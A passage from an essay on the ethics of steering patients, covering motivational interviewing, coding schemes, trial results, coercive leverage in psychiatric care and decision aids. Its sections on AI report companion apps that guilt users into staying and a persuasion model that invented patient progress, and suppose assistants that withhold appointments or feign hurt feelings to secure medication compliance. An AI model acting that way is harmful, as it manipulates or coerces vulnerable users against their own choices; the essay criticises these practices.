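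This does not fully answer the charge of covert influence. Tom also had his own arguments for smoking, and the nurse gave them as little attention as she politely could. The psychologist Carl Rogers, whose client-centred counselling is the foundation of the method, strongly opposed reinforcing some of a client's statements and not others, but his student Charles Truax analysed transcripts of his sessions and found that Rogers did this himself. *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 2012) explains that people who argue for a position on something important tend to move toward it, "as long as they don't feel coerced or unduly influenced". The method may therefore work partly because clients don't notice the steering, much as Bovens suspected of nudges.

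The nurse gave Tom hardly any reasons, so she did little to persuade him. It is less clear whether she manipulated him. She does fairly well on Blumenthal-Barby's questions. She blocked no options, and Tom could have refused without losing anything. He would also expect a nurse to favour quitting, though he probably did not realise why she repeated one half of his sentence and not the other. She could have removed most of the doubt by saying at the start that she hoped to help him think about quitting, and asking if he minded.

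The steering is harder to defend when sustain talk contains a medical question. Suppose a woman with atrial fibrillation hesitates to take warfarin because she fears bleeding. A counsellor trained to move away from sustain talk might acknowledge the fear and ask what she hopes the drug will do for her. But bleeding is a material risk, so under *Montgomery* her doctor has to discuss it. Steering past her worry would repeat McLellan's mistake, though more gently. A clinician who uses the method therefore has to answer such questions fully before drawing out the patient's reasons for treatment.

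### When to steer and when to stay neutral

Miller thinks a counsellor should decide consciously whether to favour one outcome. A counsellor who decides not to is in equipoise. He would stay neutral with someone deciding whether to have children. He feels more inclined to steer a teenager toward using condoms, and has no doubt about steering a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine. He would also steer a drunk driver, partly because the driver endangers other people.

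For doubtful cases, Miller recommends a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would accept that the counsellor had no opinion about what this client should do. The test reflects the public's interest in sober drivers but gives little indication of the client's goals. It is also hard to reconcile with Miller and Rollnick's earlier rule that the change must serve the client rather than anyone else. The drunk driver has his own reasons to stop, such as staying alive and out of prison, but Miller does not rely on them.

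Staying neutral takes skill, because a counsellor can favour one side without noticing. Miller recommends a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the arguments for and against a change when she asks questions, reflects and summarises. He and Rollnick do not count this as motivational interviewing, which avoids seeking out sustain talk (the patient's own arguments against changing). A decisional balance is closer to shared decision-making, and it suits preference-sensitive decisions better than motivational interviewing does. For example, a woman choosing between two equally effective cancer drugs needs to explore her fears about both.

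A training page from UNC School of Medicine (2025) advises counsellors who plan to be neutral to tell the client so. It also advises them to say that discomfort over a hard decision is normal and that they will support the client until he decides. Clients have at least as much reason to want to know when the counsellor does have a preference.

### Persuading with permission

Researchers and trainers judge how well a counsellor uses the method by scoring recordings of her sessions, usually a random 20 minutes. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out the standard scheme, known as MITI. Coders count particular kinds of remark and rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on four scales.

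Small changes in wording can change how a statement is coded. A clinician who says she thinks cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice "for most people in your situation" is giving information, but if she says it is the best choice "for you", the code is Persuade. If she then adds, "What do you think about this as an option?", the code becomes Persuade with Permission. The table applies the manual's rules to sentences that Tom's nurse might have said.

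| Sentence | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Many people use patches for several weeks." | Giving Information | Neutral, with no pressure to act |
| "You'd feel so much better if you quit." | Persuade | An open attempt to change his mind, without permission |
| "Could I tell you what has worked for others?" | Seeking Collaboration | Asks before advising |
| "I'd suggest patches, but they may not be for you." | Persuade with Permission | Advice he is free to dismiss |
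| "Nobody can make this decision except you." | Emphasizing Autonomy | Leaves responsibility with him |
| "You've got a cough like that and you still smoke?" | Confront | Criticises him |

A clinician can get permission to give advice in three ways. The client may ask for it, the clinician may ask whether she can give it, or she may word it so that the client can easily ignore it. Permission can come before, during or just after the advice, and can last for several minutes. It ends if the clinician changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan.

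Only Persuade and Confront count against a counsellor. Persuade covers attempts to change someone's mind with "logic, compelling arguments, self-disclosure, or facts", so a doctor loses marks if she openly gives her patient good reasons without asking permission first. On two of the four scales, however, a counsellor scores higher for steering the client. She earns a 5 for "cultivating change talk" if she consistently tries to strengthen the client's arguments for change, and a 5 for "softening sustain talk" if she consistently tries to weaken his arguments against it.

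This nearly reverses the ordering in Faden and Beauchamp, who regard open argument as the least controlling form of influence. Moyers and colleagues have a practical reason for their scheme, since ambivalent people tend to defend whichever side the clinician attacks. Argument is therefore less effective with them, but no less respectful. The permission rule is more useful for ethics, because it lets a clinician argue openly once the patient has agreed to listen.

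A high score also doesn't show that the client really wants the change. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2019) point out in *Coding Client Language in Motivational Interviewing for HIV Medication Adherence* that coders don't usually record whether a client's motivation is autonomous. "I want to see my grandchild grow up" and "My wife will leave me if I don't quit" both count as change talk.

### Effects on patients' behaviour

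A 2013 meta-analysis by Brad Lundahl and colleagues provides the broadest estimate for medical care, pooling 48 randomised trials with 9,618 participants. The odds of a good outcome were 1.55 times as high with motivational interviewing as with the comparison treatment. If 20 of 100 patients would improve with the comparison treatment, about 28 would improve with motivational interviewing. But this average covers outcomes as different as dental health, body weight and HIV viral load.

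Reviews of single behaviours are less encouraging. They include a 2019 Cochrane review of trials on smoking by Nicola Lindson and colleagues, a 2016 review of trials on drinking among young adults by David Foxcroft and colleagues, and a 2024 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* on physical activity.

| Behaviour | Compared with | Result of motivational interviewing | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | No treatment | 0.84 times as likely to quit (95% interval 0.63 to 1.12) | Low |
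| Quitting smoking | Another stop-smoking treatment | 1.24 times as likely (0.91 to 1.69) | Low |
| Drinking | No or other intervention | 12.5 drinks a week instead of 13.7 | Moderate |
| Physical activity | Programmes without it | About 1,300 more steps a day | Low |

The smoking results are compatible with a useful benefit or none at all. Foxcroft and colleagues considered the effect on drinking too small to matter in practice. In the physical activity trials, the advantage disappeared when the comparison programme was equally intensive, so extra time and attention may explain much of it.

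Effects this small make it hard to believe that the method overrides anyone's will. They also weaken any defence of covert steering that relies on its benefits. This is especially true for smoking, where clinicians can offer treatments with much better evidence, such as nicotine replacement.

### Language models as counsellors

Language models can imitate the method closely. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested a University of Toronto chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Engineers and experienced clinicians wrote its instructions together. They had to stop it from talking too much, assuming how much people smoked, and rushing them into a plan. A second copy of the model checked each reply for harmful content, such as a suggestion to smoke.

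The researchers paid 106 smokers to talk to the chatbot, typically for about 19 minutes. Most had little confidence that they could quit. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. The importance they attached to quitting rose by half a point, but readiness to quit did not change significantly. About 60% of participants gained confidence, and about 14% lost some.

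The study had no control group, and the researchers selected people mainly for low confidence. Some would probably have given a higher score a week later without any conversation, because unusually low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. Ali and colleagues cite a study of human counsellors in which confidence rose by 2.5 points, but that was after five sessions over ten weeks. They chose confidence as their main outcome because it predicts quitting, but a rise in confidence doesn't show that anyone quit.

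The fidelity scores were much more impressive. Automated scoring rated 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. GPT-4o also did this scoring, but the researchers checked it against human coders on ten transcripts. Participants gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48% of their ratings were perfect, compared with 11% of the chatbot's. The chatbot scored poorly on showing interest in the participant "as a whole person".

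Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, show that a test can easily overstate a counsellor's skill. They turned transcripts from the Toronto study into 83 profiles of smokers and had a newer model, GPT-5.2, play both clients and counsellors. One counsellor was deliberately persuasive and confrontational. Another used the Toronto chatbot's instructions, and a third added guidance on which strategy to use at each stage. Ordinary simulated clients could use their whole profile from the start. Stricter ones revealed their motives only when the counsellor asked appropriately, and could end the conversation. A conversation counted as a success if the client committed to a next step.

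| Counsellor | Success, ordinary clients | Success, stricter clients | MITI score, ordinary clients | MITI score, stricter clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.05 |
| Toronto instructions | 94% | 23% | 4.70 | 3.81 |
| Toronto instructions with guidance | 100% | 99% | 4.44 | 4.37 |

The ordinary clients agreed to almost anything, so a developer who tested a counsellor on them would learn very little. The confrontational counsellor had clearly lower MITI scores, but the other two scored almost the same, even when one succeeded four times as often as the other. The stricter test has its own bias, though, because Zhu and colleagues programmed its clients to resist confrontation and gave the guided counsellor the same signals about the client's stage that controlled the simulation. Those clients also made up facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 7% for the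 human smokers. The results are better evidence about how to test counsellors than about which one would help Tom.

Other trials show the same gap between what people say and what they do. *Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week experiment where 54 people used an exercise app with or without a language-model coach. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app and believed more strongly that activity was good for them, but their wearable devices showed no clear advantage. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes a model that combined motivational interviewing with advice suited to people's readiness to change their diet. It helped them reflect and form intentions, but these may not change what they eat.

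### When the instruction is to persuade

A model without these counselling instructions behaves differently. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to play a robot that persuades people to attend physiotherapy. They produced 14 dialogues with an imaginary elderly patient, who always gave the same four replies: he was not in the mood, he still did not want to go, his knee hurt, and he thought he had the flu.

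After the patient first refused, the model asked about his reasons in only two dialogues. It mostly praised the benefits of physiotherapy, which coders would probably score as Persuade. In some dialogues it referred to his progress in therapy, although its instructions mentioned none. When he complained about his knee, it usually suggested an adjusted session that might relieve the pain, without knowing what was wrong. In every dialogue, it stopped urging him once he mentioned the flu.

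Vonschallen and colleagues then asked 27 people to rate five of the dialogues. They found the model more persuasive when it was told to be expressive and assertive, or was given the patient's age and former job. None of the raters was a patient deciding whether to attend, so their ratings cannot show that such messages improve attendance. The dialogues do show that a model can sound sympathetic while giving unsound advice.

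### Rules and judgement

A developer could instruct an assistant to follow several of the method's norms, such as asking before giving advice, telling the user that the choice is theirs, and never arguing with, shaming or warning a user who has declined to discuss a subject. Reviewers could check transcripts for adherence to these norms, much as MITI coders do.

Rules about asking permission can become empty rituals. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to lower a counsellor's rating for partnership if she asks permission before virtually every comment, sounds insincere or doesn't give the client time to answer. A chatbot can easily make the last mistake by asking "Would you like some suggestions?" and listing six in the same message. The developer could require it to wait for an answer before continuing.

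Timing is harder to reduce to a rule. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial in which therapists followed a manual that required every client to make a plan for change by the end of one session. About two-thirds of the clients were ready, and as a group they used almost no drugs for a year. Among the rest, commitment to change collapsed when planning began, and they kept using drugs, though half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have noticed their reluctance and dropped the plan. In a 2005 meta-analysis, motivational interviewing had twice the effect in trials without a manual as in trials with one, although the trials may have differed in other ways.

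The Toronto team told their chatbot to delay planning until sustain talk had declined, which is a better rule than a fixed deadline. The rule still depends on interpreting the person correctly. "I suppose I could cut down" may be the start of a commitment or a polite way to end the conversation, and a chatbot that reads only text can't use tone of voice to tell which. It must also judge whether a worry about a drug is reluctance or a request for information, and whether a stated goal is the user's own or a spouse's.

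The model alone should not decide whether to steer a user. A developer can list clear cases in advance, such as supporting people who want to quit smoking and staying neutral about having children, and tell the assistant to explore both sides in other cases. The decision should also depend on the user's purpose. Someone who opens a stop-smoking app has already chosen quitting as a goal, unlike someone who mentions cigarettes while asking a general chatbot about a cough. A question from the manual would suit the second person: "Would it be all right if we spent some time talking about smoking?"

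## Leverage in community mental health care

Tom could ignore his nurse's suggestions without losing anything. Psychiatric patients who live in the community often have less freedom, because the people who want them to take medication may also influence where they live, how they get their money and whether they go back to hospital. Leverage means using something patients want or fear losing, such as housing, money or approval, to get them to accept treatment.

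### A ladder of pressures

In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked five pressures that clinicians put on reluctant patients: persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducements, threats and compulsion. They thought clinicians need a stronger justification for each one than for the one before.

*Persuasion or coercion?* (Valenti and Giacco, 2022) illustrates the first four steps with the case of a 40-year-old man who has schizophrenia and lives alone with practically no social contact. He hears voices and believes his neighbours are spying on him. Medication has helped him before. He now refuses it but will still see the community team. He has never harmed himself or anyone else.

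His clinician first tries persuasion, explaining why the medication matters and that without it he may stay distressed or get worse. When this fails, she turns to interpersonal leverage, which relies on the patient's emotional ties to someone. She has often helped him avoid eviction, and she now tells him that it is frustrating to keep caring for him unless he engages more with treatment.

The clinician next uses an inducement. The man wants a television, which he can afford only if the welfare office pays, and his application needs the team's support. She promises to help with it if he engages more. When the landlord writes again to say that he intends to evict the man, she makes a threat, telling him that the team will help him keep his flat only if he takes medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre.

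The case stops before the last step, compulsion, in which clinicians would use legal powers to treat him against his will. They could detain him in hospital, if the law allowed it, or put him on a community treatment order, which typically lets them return a patient to hospital if he stops treatment.

### Offers and threats

"If you take the medication I will help you, and if you don't I won't" can be either an inducement or a threat. Szmukler and Appelbaum distinguish the two with a test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, which compares the result of refusing with a moral baseline, meaning how the clinician ought to treat the patient anyway. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the patient worse off than that baseline, and an inducement otherwise.

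Suppose a nurse tells a patient that he can leave hospital only if he takes his tablets. This is a threat if he came in voluntarily and has a right to leave, but an offer if a court has detained him for six weeks and he could not otherwise leave. Wertheimer also holds that a threat coerces only when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative. For example, a cashier is not coerced if she hands over the day's takings because someone threatens to steal her sandwich.

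The test can move a proposal up the ladder. If supporting welfare applications is part of the team's job, the man is entitled to help with a television whether or not he takes medication. Making that help conditional on medication is then a mild threat, even though the help looks like a favour. The threat about his flat is much more serious, because he can hardly be expected to choose homelessness.

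People disagree, however, about what clinicians owe their patients. Michael Dunn and colleagues proposed in 2012 that professional duties of care should set the baseline. This helps in ordinary cases but not in all. For example, the housekeeping ultimatum that Hertzberg and colleagues described was a threat only if the home-care staff still owed the man whatever care they could give in his dirty flat.

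Housing tied to treatment raises the same problem. Suppose a programme offers the man with schizophrenia a subsidised flat if he accepts treatment. If he has no other claim to a flat, this is an offer, because refusing leaves him no worse off. If he has a right to housing, as some critics of the practice believe, it is a threat. Once he has moved in, a new demand that he take medication or leave would also be a threat, because he could lose his home. If he agreed to the condition at the start, the landlord can claim to be only enforcing their agreement, but a homeless man has little power to negotiate the terms.

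Programmes can also house people without requiring treatment. A Canadian trial reported in 2014 gave homes on these terms to homeless people with mental illness. In the last six months, 62% of this group were housed the whole time, compared with 31% of those who received the usual services. The trial did not compare this approach directly with housing tied to treatment, but it undermines the claim that landlords must require treatment to keep tenants housed.

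A clinician's disappointment is harder to classify, because nobody has a right to other people's approval. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital patient, Mika, who has bipolar disorder and has applied for a place in assisted living. She is tired and wants to skip group therapy, but her psychiatrist says he would be very disappointed. She goes because he will soon write a report that affects her application, and she suspects that he failed to support another patient who was reluctant about treatment. In a second version, a peer support worker who has no part in the report uses the same words, and Mika goes because she doesn't want to let him down.

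By Wertheimer's test, neither man threatens her. Hempeler and colleagues nevertheless think that the psychiatrist coerces Mika, even if he would never have marked her down. In their view, a proposal is coercive when the patient believes that refusing would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be, the circumstances justify that belief, and she understandably sees no reasonable alternative. Because the belief must be justified, a delusional fear would not count, and a nurse's disappointment would count only if Mika had good reason to think that the nurse's opinion would reach the report.

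Mika's choice is no freer because her psychiatrist meant well. Still, it is odd to say that he coerced her without knowing it, and Faden and Beauchamp's definition of coercion rules this out because it requires an intentional threat. He could have solved the problem by telling her that missing one session would not affect his report, and Hempeler and colleagues recommend that clinicians say this kind of thing explicitly.

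### How common leverage is, and what it achieves

For *Use of Leverage to Improve Adherence to Psychiatric Treatment in the Community* (2005), John Monahan and colleagues interviewed about 200 outpatients at each of five American sites: Chicago, Durham, San Francisco, Tampa and Worcester. At each site, between 44% and 59% had experienced at least one of four kinds of leverage.

| Lever | What the patient faced | Share of patients, by site |
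|---|---|---|
| Housing | A home that seemed to require treatment | 23–40% |
| Criminal justice | Lenient handling of a case in return for treatment | 15–30% |
| Outpatient commitment | A judge's order to follow a treatment plan | 12–20% |
| Money | Someone who managed their funds and tied access to treatment | 7–19% |

Tom Burns and colleagues found less leverage in England in 2011. Of 417 patients, 35% had experienced it at some point. The share ranged from 15% of those without psychosis to 63% of those who misused drugs or alcohol. Housing was again the most common lever, at 24%. Neither sample was nationally representative. In the American study, the housing question was whether patients had "felt" that they had to stay in treatment, so some may have reported a condition their landlord never set.

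Patients may comply under pressure and resent it. In a study of nearly 200 outpatients in San Francisco, those who felt more coerced were more likely to say they took their medication as prescribed, but were less satisfied with their care.

Stefan Priebe and colleagues tested an inducement in FIAT, an English trial published in 2013. They recruited 141 patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders who had missed at least a quarter of their antipsychotic injections. Teams chosen at random paid their patients £15 for each injection for a year. Those patients received 85% of their injections, up from 69%, while the unpaid patients received 71%, up from 67%. After statistical adjustment, the payments raised adherence by 11.5 percentage points. Paid patients also rated their quality of life higher, but they had no fewer hospital admissions and their clinicians did not see significantly more improvement.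 The advantage in adherence disappeared once the payments stopped.

Nobody has a right to £15 for an injection, so the payment was an offer. Gergel and Szmukler (2016), in *The ethics of coercion in community mental health care*, still object to such payments because patients who already take their medication get nothing and the money influences the poorest most. After months of payments, a patient may also come to depend on them, so that stopping medication means losing income. This makes refusing harder over time, though the offer still isn't a threat by Wertheimer's test. Gergel and Szmukler suspect that the extra income explains the better quality of life. If so, paying the patients unconditionally might have helped them just as much.

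Burns and colleagues tested compulsion in OCTET, another English trial from 2013. They randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis who were leaving involuntary hospital care to either a community treatment order or a short period of supervised leave. The median initial period of compulsion was 183 days with the order and 8 days with leave. Within a year, 36% of each group had been readmitted to hospital.

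Both groups left hospital under some compulsion, so OCTET compared long compulsion with short compulsion rather than with none. Doctors may also have kept the patients they thought most needed an order out of the trial. Even so, about six more months of restricted liberty did not detectably reduce readmissions, and reducing them was the main reason for having the orders. Gergel and Szmukler cite an earlier estimate that 85 people would have to be under such an order to prevent one admission. If each step up the ladder needs a stronger justification, community treatment orders lack the justification their supporters most often give.

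### Open alternatives and ultimatums

Valenti and Giacco analysed what 227 mental health workers in nine countries said about the ladder in 36 focus groups in 2014. The psychiatrists, nurses, social workers and others discussed the man with schizophrenia and a woman with bipolar disorder whose contact with her daughters was at stake. They disagreed about whether each of the four steps, including persuasion, was coercive.

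The difference between encouragement and coercion depended largely on whether staff presented open alternatives or an ultimatum. A Canadian psychiatrist described telling patients what their choices were and what they would need to do to get what they wanted, and considered this encouragement. A British social worker described a more questionable form of persuasion: "Do this or, you know…". Valenti and Giacco explain the difference logically. A clinician who says "If you take the medication, I will support your application" might still support it if the patient refuses, whereas "I will support it only if you take the medication" rules that out. They conclude that influence becomes coercive when staff use a lever, make an "only if" offer and leave the patient without a free choice.

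The wording is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead. A surgeon who tells a man with a burst appendix that he can have an operation or probably die gives him two options only because the illness has ruled out the others. A clinician can also list several options in a friendly voice when her patient knows he will lose his flat if he chooses the wrong one. It matters more whether the clinician herself has taken away an option the patient was entitled to.

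Some participants also used "coercion" to describe manipulation. One psychiatrist gave the example of a patient who does not think he is psychotic, to whom the clinician stresses a drug's effect on depression without mentioning its effect on psychosis. The patient faces no threat, but he doesn't know what he is agreeing to.

Predictions are especially easy to mistake for threats. A Swedish psychiatrist said that he reminds patients how things can "end up" if they don't take their medicine, but that he doesn't mean this as a threat. Gergel and Szmukler point out that a patient may still hear it as a threat, because the person predicting a return to hospital may belong to the team that would send the patient there.

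English guidance from 2007 forbade staff to threaten detention to get a patient's consent. Gergel and Szmukler think that staff often do so anyway, and that a lawful threat may sometimes be better than detention itself. A manic patient who accepts tablets at home to avoid detention keeps more freedom than one who is detained. They add that a ban staff ignore leaves the practice unregulated. Their argument is reasonable when doctors really could and would detain the patient, but if they could not, the threat is also a lie.

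The focus groups included no patients, who often see the same conversation differently. Hempeler and colleagues cite two studies in which patients reported informal coercion, meaning coercive pressure without formal legal powers, and nurses said that in more than half of those cases they had used only persuasion. They also cite a London study of 100 newly admitted patients, in which two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave.

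For *Voluntary in quotation marks* (2022), Potthoff, Gather and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Germany who had experienced formal coercion, such as involuntary admission. One recalled being offered tobacco for attending occupational therapy. Another's mother said that unless her child went to hospital, she could not go to work for fear of what might happen. The pressure people felt depended on their relationship with the speaker and on the setting. One patient remembered noticing a bench with restraining straps in the admission room. Fourteen interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they show why a transcript of a clinician's words may not capture the pressure a patient felt.

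### Levers that an AI assistant or its deployer could hold

A general chatbot can withhold little that its users can't find elsewhere. A hospital, insurer or housing agency that deploys an AI health assistant may control much more, including access to care. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, already makes its coverage of some equipment depend on monitored behaviour. It keeps paying for a sleep apnoea breathing machine only if the patient uses it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period early in treatment. Many of these machines send usage data automatically.

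An assistant could apply conditions like this to other services. Suppose the clinic treating the man with schizophrenia used one that would not book his appointments until he confirmed that he had taken his medication. That would be a threat, because he is entitled to see his team either way. A receptionist might make an exception if he were in distress, but the software would do so only if the clinic had set it up to.

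Insurers could also use an assistant to offer rewards. American rules let many employers' health plans make up to 30% of the cost of an employee's cover depend on health-related targets. Whether a discount is a reward for those who take part or a penalty for those who don't depends on what everyone ought to pay. The way a payment is presented also affects behaviour. In a 2016 trial by Mitesh Patel and colleagues, employees who could earn $1.40 a day for walking 7,000 steps reached the target on 35% of days, against 30% for those offered no payment. Employees who received $42 at the start of each month, and lost $1.40 for each day they missed the target, reached it on 45% of days. An insurer with an assistant could run similar tests on its customers and would have a financial reason to choose the version that feels like a penalty.

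Reports to clinicians about whether patients take their medication are another possible lever. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic tablet with a sensor that records when the patient swallows it, and patients can share the record with their doctors. Because the system monitors patients, it seems a particularly poor choice for a man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him. The agency noted that the manufacturer had not shown that the system improved adherence.

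Chatbot companies may contact other people as well. OpenAI said in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. A rule like this is not leverage if the company discloses it and applies it whether or not the user follows the chatbot's advice, but it would become leverage if the assistant offered not to report users who complied. Even without such an offer, an assistant that can alert the man's team and also urges him to restart medication puts him in much the same position as Mika. It should tell him beforehand what it reports, to whom, and whether that includes his refusing its advice.

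The most direct evidence of emotional pressure by chatbots comes from companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave when users said goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies from five of the apps used an emotional tactic, such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, so developers can avoid these tactics.

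De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Some replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the effect, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. The participants had only just met the chatbot, so the experiments don't show how people with a long attachment would respond. The experiments also measured whether people kept chatting, not whether they changed a decision about their health.

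A developer could use similar messages to get the man to take his tablets, for example by having the assistant say it would feel hurt if he stopped. Two Canadian nurses in the focus groups objected to interpersonal leverage even between people, and one called it unprofessional. The assistant's version is worse in one respect, because a developer who scripts hurt feelings for their effect has no good grounds for claiming that the assistant has them, and is manipulating the user. A nurse who says she is disappointed may be telling the truth, and her patient may know her well enough to judge how much her opinion should count.

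Attachment to an AI also makes access to it more valuable. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Suppose a company offered the man an artificial companion for as long as he took his medication. He has no right to one, so this would be an offer under Wertheimer's test. But after a few months, a man with practically no other social contact might find the companion harder to give up than £15.

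## Patient decision aids

A patient decision aid sets out the options for a decision, with the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients clarify what matters to them. Its developers try not to favour any option, unlike a clinician who wants the patient to choose a particular one and so frames a risk, preselects an answer or makes help conditional on treatment. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, an aid may be a pamphlet, a video or a website, and it supplements a conversation with a clinician.

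### A statin aid, screen by screen

HealthLink BC's *Statins*, an online aid from British Columbia's public health information service, is for people deciding whether to take a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The first screen presents two options, taking a statin or relying on healthy habits alone. People who already have heart disease learn that the aid isn't for them, because doctors strongly recommend statins in their case. Everyone else sees what happens to 100 people over ten years.

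| Starting risk | Heart attack or stroke without a statin | With a statin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| High | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The text states the risk both ways, telling a low-risk reader that 3 of 100 people like her will have a heart attack or stroke without a statin and that 97 will not. Relative reductions alone would make statins look better for low-risk patients (33%) than for high-risk ones (25%), who benefit most. About 5 in 100 people develop diabetes within four years on a statin, compared with 4 to 5 in 100 without one. Some people on statins report more muscle aches, but it is unclear whether the drug causes them.

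The second screen compares the options side by side and adds four short stories. Becky and Charles decide to take a statin, while Diego and Carole decide to change their habits first.

The third screen is a values exercise, in which the reader sees four pairs of opposing statements and marks which statement in each pair matters more to her. One pair contrasts not minding medicine that lowers her risk with hating "the idea of taking a pill every day." She can add reasons of her own. HealthLink BC doesn't turn her answers into a recommendation. On the fourth screen she marks which way she is leaning, and on the fifth she answers three factual questions, such as whether people at low risk benefit as much as people at high risk. She also rates how sure she feels. She can take her doctor a summary that lists her answers and any facts she should review.

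NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, gives higher estimates of the benefit in its own aid, *Should I take a statin?*. It puts the benefit at 7 in 100 for people with a 20% risk, compared with 5 in the other aid, and at 4 in 100 for people with a 10% risk, compared with 2. NICE modelled high-intensity statins and counted angina as well as heart attacks and strokes. It also estimates that the drug causes muscle pain in 2 in 100 people. Neither aid is necessarily wrong, and a doctor can work out why they differ because both give their definitions and sources.

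### The international standards

By 2003 hundreds of aids were available or in development, and patients had no easy way to tell which were reliable. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers and clinicians founded the collaboration, known as IPDAS, to set standards for the aids. More than 100 people from 14 countries, including patients, clinicians and policymakers, voted on the first checklist.

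The version for certifying aids has 44 criteria. Six are required for a tool to count as a decision aid, such as describing each option's benefits and harms. Ten more guard against harmful bias, and four of those apply only to screening tests. Assessors score each of the ten from 1 to 4, and an aid needs at least 3 on every one that applies. The remaining 28 concern quality and have no pass mark.

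Balance is the standard that most clearly separates an aid from the techniques in the 2010 proposal. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) define it as a complete and unbiased presentation of the options, in both content and format. A complete presentation may have to include the option of doing nothing. An unbiased one gives positive and negative information equal weight and doesn't judge either. They reason that people facing a difficult choice use mental shortcuts, so an unbalanced layout can sway them more than the facts do.

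Developers have mostly checked balance by asking patients. Across ten studies, the share of users who called an aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. The share was at least 70% for the six aids that showed options side by side and no more than 57% for the other four, although the aids differed in many other ways. Patients also can't notice an option that the developer left out. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, mapped 20 aids as decision trees and found that 12 had branches the aid never discussed. Several aids grouped different courses of action under the single option of not taking the treatment. The statin aid has the same fault, because its second option covers both refusing statins for good and trying a better diet for six months before deciding.

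Under the evidence standards, developers should use up-to-date, critically appraised research and state how much confidence it deserves. HealthLink BC, for instance, rates its evidence on heart attacks and strokes as high quality and its evidence on diabetes as moderate. The voters could not agree to require patients' stories, largely because stories might bias readers.

Developers should also disclose who paid for the aid and whether its funders or authors stand to gain or lose from what patients choose. A team led by Michael Barry also wanted to bar funding from companies that profit from one of the options. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids*, the team found no direct evidence that disclosure reduces biased decisions, but recommended disclosure because there is broad consensus for it elsewhere in medicine.

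Many aids fall short of these standards. In *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, fewer than a quarter of the aids reviewed stated whether their authors stood to gain or lose. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* rated nine aids about clot-dissolving drugs. Only three met all six criteria for counting as a decision aid, and none met every criterion for certification.

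### What the trials found

The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, and the control groups received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Measure | What it records | Result with an aid | Certainty |
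|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Score on questions about the facts | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | Share of people who judge the chances correctly | 1.94 times as high | High |
| Values-based choice | Share whose choice matches their informed values | 1.75 times as high | Moderate |
| Passive role | Share who leave the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as high | High |
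| Decision regret | How sorry people are about their choice | No difference | High |

A ratio of 1.94 means, for example, that if 30 of 100 people would judge their risk correctly with usual care, about 58 would do so with an aid.

The third measure comes closest to the aim of beneficent persuasion. Researchers calculate it from what a patient understands, what she values and what she chose. If she understands the options and says that avoiding surgery matters most to her, but has the operation anyway, her choice doesn't match her values. Only 21 of the 209 trials supplied results for this measure, which is why the certainty of the evidence is moderate. The measure also depends on whether the questions about values capture what she cares about.

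The result on regret suggests that frank information about harms doesn't make patients regret their choices more, or make them happier with those choices. Aids used before a visit did not change its length, and aids used during the visit added about a minute and a half.

These results weaken Swindell and colleagues' argument that a patient needs rebiasing because she would otherwise be left to make a bad choice alone. A clinician who gives her a decision aid is still helping her, and can correct a false belief about risk without favouring an option.

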